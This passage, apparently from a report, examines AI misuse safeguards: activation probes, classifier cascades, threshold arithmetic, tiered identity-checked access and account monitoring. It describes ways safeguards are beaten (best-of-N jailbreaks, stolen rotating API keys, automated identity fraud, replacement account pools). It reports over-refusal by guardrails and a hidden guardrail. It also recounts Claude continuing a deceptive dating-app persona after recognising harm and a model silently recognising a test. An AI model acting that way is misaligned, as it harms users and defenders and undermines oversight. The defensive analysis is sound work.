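Since the first stage made up most of the remaining cost, the next saving had to come from there. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to work out the next word and then discards. A probe reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

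score = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are the values the probe learns in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed **a**, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion.

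Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. The newer probe did better. It missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming. That was close to the result for a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

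A probe and a text classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, whose errors overlapped more. In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

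The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This eightfold reduction, multiplied by the earlier factor of 5.4, accounts for the 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their baseline is the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. The saving is about 29-fold compared with Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

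| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

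Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. None of them got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Anthropic calls this the strongest result of the four, and the discovery rate was the lowest, but the counts are very small. At the two-stage cascade's rate, red-teamers would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence about which of the two is stronger. At the original design's rate, they would have found between three and four, so an improvement over that design is likely but not certain. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions between campaigns, which makes the results harder to compare. The evidence that the final system needs less computation is much stronger than the evidence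 that it is harder to break.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system ran alongside live traffic for measurement. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. However, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original system refused only 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The average also covers all users, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens. Refusals probably fall mainly on the chemists and biologists who do, and the average doesn't show how often they are refused.

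### Monitors that read internal activity at other developers

Google, OpenAI and the start-up Reflection AI all reported in 2026 that they had built probes against cyber misuse.

Google DeepMind's main difficulty was that probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports. A probe that averages its score over the whole text will barely register 50 harmful tokens in a file of 50,000, because they are only 0.1% of the text. The team's better designs use the highest score from any single token or any short window of about ten tokens, so harmless padding cannot dilute the signal.

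Their cascade has two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. With Flash handling about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues separately report that such a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products.

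Kramár and colleagues also found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal state. These positions don't directly conflict, since Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a probe and a classifier combined, and Google's probes read only requests. Still, Google's result is a reason not to rely on a probe alone. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6 and describes them as one part of a set of defences that also includes trained refusals and offline detection.

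Reflection AI's work concerns agents, which may run commands for hours. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided long sessions into pieces, such as one request or one action, and labelled each piece separately. They used roughly a million of these pieces to train a probe that has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session. The labels let the probe learn where in a session the harm occurs, so its score can fall again if the model refuses.

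The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large Chinese model that read the text. Alfano and colleagues had set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe's lead was much smaller at detecting whether a session contained any harm, where it caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged more pieces labelled harmless, 10.8% against 7.2%, though manual inspection suggested that some of these were harmful. Kimi K3 had no special training for the task, while the probe was trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels. The comparison shows that a specialised probe can beat a general model at locating harm, but it doesn't show how the probe would compare with a text classifier trained on the same million pieces.

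The text monitors did better than the probe on other material. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions and the probe scored every token. All three text monitors in the study also outperformed the probe on short, isolated cybersecurity requests when few false positives were acceptable.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already beaten the model's other defences. With the probe, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had never faced the probe, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive attacks. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on an extra graphics processor cut the system's output by 0.6%, while running it on one of the four existing processors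 cut output by 4.8%. Both reductions are modest but larger than expected from counting arithmetic operations, because the system has to hold each token until its score arrives.

Other researchers are trying to read activations without training a probe on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons of open-weight models to detect harmful text (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of trained classifiers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated activations into readable descriptions (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The method suits audits better than live guardrails,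 which need a score within a fraction of a second.

### Open classifiers: fixed categories or a policy supplied at run time

A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, and only someone who can read those activations can use it. A business that uses a model through an API can't add a probe, but it can download a text classifier and run it on the model's inputs and outputs.

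Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, classifies requests and answers under a fixed list of unsafe categories. *RealGuard* (2026), a study of such safeguards, groups versions 3 and 4 with the classifiers that output a label without writing out any reasoning first, which keeps them quick. A business whose rules match the list can use Llama Guard unchanged, but a games forum that wants to catch posts about cheating would probably need to train its own classifier.

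OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for platforms that want to set their own rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and the text to judge, and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. A forum can write a rule on cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model. Researchers can also give the model someone else's rules, as they did in *CourtGuard* (2026) with the safety policies of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Some classifiers combine built-in categories with a supplied policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes one whose categories range from drug crimes to hacking, with an optional policy that can adjust them at run time.

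This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller, against 52.2% for the company's internal tool and about 32% for the ordinary models from which it made the two classifiers. Because a single wrong label fails an item, these scores don't mean that the models get most single decisions wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. It also warns that the models' written reasoning may contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy, so a moderator can't treat it as a reliable record of why the model blocked something.

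OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, also reads a policy at run time and serves as the second stage of a cascade. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant traffic, which Safety Reasoner then examines. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack, while OpenAI's looks for a topic, so an ordinary biology question is more likely to reach the second, more compute-intensive check at OpenAI. When OpenAI launches a model, it often begins with strict policies and plenty of computing power for this check, then adjusts the policies as it learns what users do. In some launches up to October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

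## Setting how strict a guardrail is

A developer makes a classifier stricter or laxer by moving its threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse.

### Why most alarms are false

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful requests that set off an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that do. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the classifier. If π is the share of all requests that are harmful (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

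precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its classifier has a 95% detection rate. The classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests. The table shows the day's other results at three false positive rates, assuming a human reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm. These numbers are illustrative.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Hours to review every alarm |
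|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% | 16 |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | about 1.9% | 425 |
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% | 8,300 |

The middle row represents a good classifier by current standards, since 0.05% is the refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its most efficient published system, but about 98 of every 100 alarms are still false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent reoffending, calculates how accurate a classifier must be when its target is rare. For half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the classifier must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as any other case. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it must be almost 100,000 times as likely.

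Automatic blocking can work with low precision. In the middle row, the system blocks one harmless request in 2,000, which may be acceptable if it also stops 95 dangerous ones. If it blocked 1% of harmless requests, a person who sends 50 of them a day would be wrongly blocked every other day on average. Human review becomes impractical at a much lower rate of false alarms. Checking every alarm would take about 53 people working eight-hour days in the middle row and more than 1,000 in the last, where roughly one alarm in 1,050 would be real. An alarm that is right 2% of the time may justify blocking a single request, but it is poor grounds for closing somebody's account.

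Developers can raise precision by checking only the traffic where harm is more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against fraud, and adds that the acceptable precision depends on how disruptive an intervention is. A system that triggers a call back before a large bank transfer can acceptably raise more false alarms than one that blocks routine calls. If the classifier in the example examined only traffic where 1 request in 1,000 was harmful, its precision at a 0.05% false positive rate would be about 66%. In practice it would probably be lower, because harmless requests about viruses or exploits look more like harmful ones than the average request does.

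Developers rarely know the true base rate, so they often choose a threshold by deciding how many refusals to accept. For several of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold that would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how well the classifiers resisted attack. Making a guardrail stricter than that can quickly increase the number of harmless requests it blocks. If raising detection from 95% to 99% in the example also raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 1%, the service would catch four more harmful requests a day and block 95,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those four requests could do.

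### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic decided that a harmful request missed by Fable 5's classifiers could do a great deal of damage, so it set them to block any request that didn't look "very clearly safe." This meant blocking many requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

The margin catches harmful requests that score slightly too low, and it limits the damage from weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer may get the attacker help with something inside the margin, such as routine security work, but the classifiers still block the dangerous material. Anthropic judged that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were of this minor kind.

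Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release without strong safeguards, and its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic could have refined the classifiers before release, but it estimated that this would take weeks or months. The wide margin made the model less useful to biologists and security staff, but let everybody else use it in the meantime.

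Anthropic told customers that Fable 5's classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counted single queries and covered only weapons-related classifiers. A session can contain many queries, and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects. Claburn (2026) reported in The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that users were having harmless prompts blocked, including a greeting.

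A developer can also reduce false positives by retraining a classifier rather than just raising its threshold. Anthropic did this with its biology classifier in August, and said that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish detection rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version lets more harmful requests through.

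### What the system does after an alarm

A false positive matters less if the guardrail's response is mild. A refusal gives the user no answer. A partial answer, which OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages, includes whatever is harmless. The system can also pass the request to a weaker model, which attempts a full answer but can do less damage. Or it can let the answer through and silently log the exchange for later review.

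OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring for its API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company watches for suspicious activity and temporarily restricts access when it passes a threshold. For customers with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less stored traffic to review. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added an extra check that can delay an answer before it is finished. The system tells the user about the delay and may offer a retry on a faster, less capable model. After many flagged requests, it may temporarily check everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity.

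Transferring a request to another model can still lower the quality of the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Fable 5's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards transferred to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so the gap does not measure the loss exactly. Transfer also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a score with the safeguards on partly measures Opus 4.8, while a score with them off describes a product that the public cannot use.

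### Whether the user is told

Users can see a refusal but not silent logging. Developers decide whether to display a notice of a transfer, and companies have handled this differently.

In September 2025 OpenAI began switching individual ChatGPT messages on sensitive and emotional subjects to models it considered better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Subscribers who had picked a particular model objected, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that they couldn't turn the switching off.

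OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its classifiers sent traffic that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2. One user noticed that the model had become slower and "very different", searched the software's logs and found GPT-5.2 there (*Ask HN*, 2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained the rerouting and said it might affect legitimate work, but at that point only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI planned to add notices to its other products within days.

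Anthropic displays a notice of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Businesses using the API have to set up switching themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

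Fable 5's guardrail on frontier AI development was an exception, and it stayed hidden until users protested. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* points out that the launch announcement promised to tell users about transfers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and model copying. Anthropic disclosed the hidden guardrail in the long system card. According to the passage quoted by thezvi, the company expected the guardrail to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

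Anthropic said it hid the guardrail because people can probe a visible one to learn where its limits are, so a visible guardrail has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. A hidden guardrail could be narrower and produce very few false positives (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). This argument has some merit, since an attacker learns from each notice that an attempt failed. But users cannot report a false positive that they cannot see, and a researcher who got a deliberately weakened answer might have spent days looking for the fault in their own code. Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It does this in the categories where it says false positives are rarest, which do not include cybersecurity.

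### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining requests that a system should answer. Its measured rate depends heavily on which harmless requests testers choose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared how often classifiers blocked harmful and harmless text. One classifier blocked harmful prompts 87 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points more often than harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. For another classifier, the gaps were 80 and 71 points. The two look about equally good on ordinary prompts, but the first would block far more requests from people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous.

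Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on protein-design requests. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts that set similar tasks but changed the target. The target might be an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous bacterium, or a toxin on an official control list. Refusal rates across all 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A high rate did not mean that a model was good at recognising risk, so the researchers also calculated

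*J* = refusal rate on the riskiest prompts − refusal rate on the benign prompts

A model scores 0 if it refuses either every request or none. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors because it refused more harmless requests without catching more of the risky ones. One weakness of the measure is that even the riskiest prompts had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them was not always correct. On a separate set of 15 requests with openly harmful aims, Opus 4.7 refused every time, while three other models refused only once in 75 attempts.

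Many models also gave partial answers, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Partial answers made up 15.8% of all responses. Nine of the 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help when given the riskiest prompts.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a cybersecurity competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate rose to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for strengthening a system against attack. It was also higher for requests that mentioned authorisation (21.8%) than for those that did not (11.6%). When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from these requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often make such claims. All three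 models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the study is unusual in using requests from people who were defending real systems.

Anthropic's more recent tests suggest that the trade-off persists in cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. On general subjects, the company reports that the model underlying Fable 5 very rarely refuses legitimate requests, so most of that product's unnecessary blocks probably come from its classifiers.

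### The complaint from defenders

Security professionals object that these errors hinder defenders more than attackers. Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Anthropic had acknowledged that a classifier it added in June flagged more of that work. Attackers can use open-weight and foreign models, while most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris compares the policy to the American export controls of the 1990s, which left browsers with weak encryption that criminals could exploit.

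In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), an engineer described the problem. Claude Code had found a simple security flaw in the engineer's own product, but a guardrail stopped it during the repair. Applying for an exemption meant providing identity documents and waiting several days. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how a guardrail can lead a legitimate customer to switch to a model without one.

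Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune at launch that the company expected to block some benign requests and was working on improvements. The company argues that the classifiers are meant to withhold abilities that attackers cannot get elsewhere, and that the margin around those abilities keeps mistakes from exposing them. Blocked users can usually still get an answer from an Opus model, and verified professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI also offers verified access, describes its approach as precautionary and expects its checks to affect only a small portion of traffic.

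Anthropic's argument for a strict guardrail is strongest where its model can do something that freely available models cannot, and weaker for ordinary flaws. When Anthropic investigated the jailbreak that led to the June export controls, it found that Kimi K2.7 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Blocking that kind of work is therefore useful mainly as a buffer around more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the harmless uses inside that buffer, but it has not published how many harmful requests the buffer stops, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is worth the hindrance to defenders.

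## Identity checks, tiered access and monitoring of accounts

A developer that can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal has to apply the same guardrails to both. With tiered access, the developer checks who its customers are and relaxes some guardrails for those it approves. It also has to watch what accounts do over days or weeks, because an approved customer can still misuse a model or have its login stolen.

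### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos is for vetted users and has fewer guardrails. For most work, the two perform about equally well. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's guardrails intervened.

At first Anthropic gave Mythos only to partners it had picked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a wider release needed stronger and more precise guardrails than any the company had yet developed. Other security teams could apply for fewer restrictions on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants as well, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers.

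| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

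Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or their business, describe their security work and confirm basic precautions, such as replacing API keys (the credentials that let software call the model) at least every seven days. Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own testing team must document the company's security programme, say who leads it and roughly how many people work in it, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show competence, for instance with professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

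The hospital engineer who wanted to confirm a flaw in the login page could probably do so under Defense Access. Writing a working exploit to convince the manager falls under Red Team Access, which a hospital without a testing team would struggle to qualify for. It could hire a testing firm, but the firm would have to join the programme and then get separate approval to work for clients.

Even the highest tier prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme also leaves the biology guardrails in place, and life scientists apply through a separate programme.

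### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes models such as GPT-6 Sol refuse fewer defensive requests but leaves the guardrails on the Astra models unchanged. Daybreak Red also relaxes the Astra guardrails and adds models specialised for cybersecurity, though one of them, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Only organisations can get Red, with a few exceptions. OpenAI gives no target time for a decision on either tier.

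Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they also go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check of the kind banks use. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a rejection or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting a fault in its own verification. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't guarantee approval.

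Organisations that apply for OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity take on legal risk. Under the terms in *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of the application page, a false statement on the form is a breach of contract. The customer must also cover third parties' claims, without the usual cap on liability, if anyone uses its approved credentials in violation of the terms. This gives customers a strong reason to keep their credentials safe.

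### What applicants give up in privacy

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, it doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Organisations in the two higher tiers must also confirm that they run background checks.

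For many businesses, sharing the content of their work is a larger concession. Members of the Cyber Verification Program must let Anthropic retain their data, unless they already have an exemption. The engineer who gave up on an exemption and used GLM 5.3 instead objected to this, among other things, because someone fixing a security hole in a product may have to leave the product's code with another company.

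### Finding patterns across many requests

Keeping prompts and answers helps detect misuse that isn't visible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Each attempt looks like an isolated failure unless it is seen alongside the others. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to be kept for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can if an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

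Checks on single messages can miss fraud, as a case that Anthropic found in 2026 shows. The operators ran more than 20 versions of a dating app in which Claude posed as the person behind about three in four profiles. Paid workers ran the rest and handled the video calls that Claude couldn't. Users paid to keep chatting, and Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), neither the payments nor the deception were visible inside any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations that Anthropic sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on, including when a user disclosed a serious illness. After these messages had been sent, Anthropic banned the accounts, which included many throwaway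 organisations, and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI developers.

Bans on this scale are routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year. Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures are hard to interpret because the total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and one fraudulent network can account for thousands of bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that isn't the rate of wrongful bans, since people who open fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some wrongly banned users probably don't bother.

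Anthropic also uses banned accounts to improve its detectors. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account was scored on how much AI had helped it and how much harm the account could do. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

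The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. The account with the highest risk score, which was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30, fewer than several low-risk accounts. But its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Accounts that used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network also tended to score high. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to cover techniques associated with high scores, and is developing signals for long autonomous operations. Guru and colleagues do not report how much more misuse the updated detectors catch.

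### Customers who allow no retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep their data, and some have contracts under which the developer stores nothing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began testing or planning ways around this.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any alarm to the customer, whose staff investigate. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but it seems weaker if the organisation itself is the attacker, because the alarm then goes to the attacker.

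OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also searches across interactions automatically, but it reports to OpenAI the type of activity it found and how severe it was. OpenAI can then restrict the account without seeing the content, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). When OpenAI announced the system in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim until OpenAI published its technical paper. OpenAI now requires the system for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention.

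### Stolen credentials and replacement accounts

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The attacker's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

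Criminals also defeat identity checks directly. Anthropic found one group automating the verification steps on currency-exchange and marketplace sites and storing the resulting accounts for later use. The same group sent victims to lookalike pages that relayed a real identity check, then took over the sessions once the victims had verified their identity. Those checks belonged to other companies, but AI developers rely on similar ones. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

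Bans have a similar weakness because accounts are easy to replace. Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning and train its own models on it. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to another pool of accounts.

Restrictions on the strongest models have worked better, at least in the cases Anthropic has published. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to access a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 account involved Fable or Mythos. The account covers only activity that Anthropic detected, so there may have been misuse it missed.

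### The arithmetic of defence in depth

No layer described so far is reliable alone, so the case for using them rests on how they combine. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. The share that gets past all of them is

share let through = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

where *m*₁ is the share that the first layer misses, *m*₂ is the share of *those* that the second also misses, and *m*₃ is the share of what remains that the third misses too. If the layers' errors are independent, all three values are 10% and the result is 0.1%, or 10 requests in 10,000. If the layers all fail on the same requests, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are 100%, and 10% get through, or 1,000 in 10,000. The second and third layers then add nothing.

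A small number of well-disguised requests can move the result much closer to the worse figure. Suppose each layer misses 90% of the disguised requests, which make up 5% of harmful requests, and 5.8% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall. But even if the errors are independent within each group, about 370 harmful requests in 10,000 get through, 37 times as many as under full independence, and nearly all of them are disguised.

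Some evidence suggests that layers of defence fail independently of one another. Alfano and colleagues' probe missed about 7% of replayed attacks that had beaten a model's other defences, hardly more than the 6% of harmful sessions it missed in ordinary testing. However, those attackers had never faced the probe. Mixing types of layer also seems to help, as it did when Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a text classifier.

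The documented attacks are closer to the bad case. In the dating-app fraud, the deception wasn't in the text, so the model's refusals and any classifier reading one exchange at a time would have failed together. A stolen key from a customer with Red Team Access could be worse, because the thief would pass the account check and also get the customer's relaxed guardrails. Layers seem to fail independently when they use different information and the attacker hasn't planned for all of them. Against a skilled attacker, 0.1% is too optimistic, but neither case shows by how much. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers both individually and together, partly because components that work alone can create a weakness when combined.

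If each attempt to get past a guardrail has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 2% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give 63%. Banning an account after 20 attempts therefore greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success, even though the ban doesn't block any particular request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued when an export-control order took Fable and Mythos offline, describes a similar strategy, which is to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and use monitoring to shut down the ones that work. But an attacker with 5,000 accounts could make 20 attempts on each, or 100,000 in total, and about 100 would succeed.

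### Ordinary users and public weights

Monitoring for a few attackers means storing and scanning everybody's conversations. Anthropic already retained data from its consumer plans before the 30-day rule, so the new arrangements for keeping logs under the customer's control help large organisations but change nothing for individuals. Identity checks are spreading too. A privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 lets Anthropic require ID scans and selfies from some Claude users and collect templates of their facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Some defenders can't get access even if they give up privacy, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

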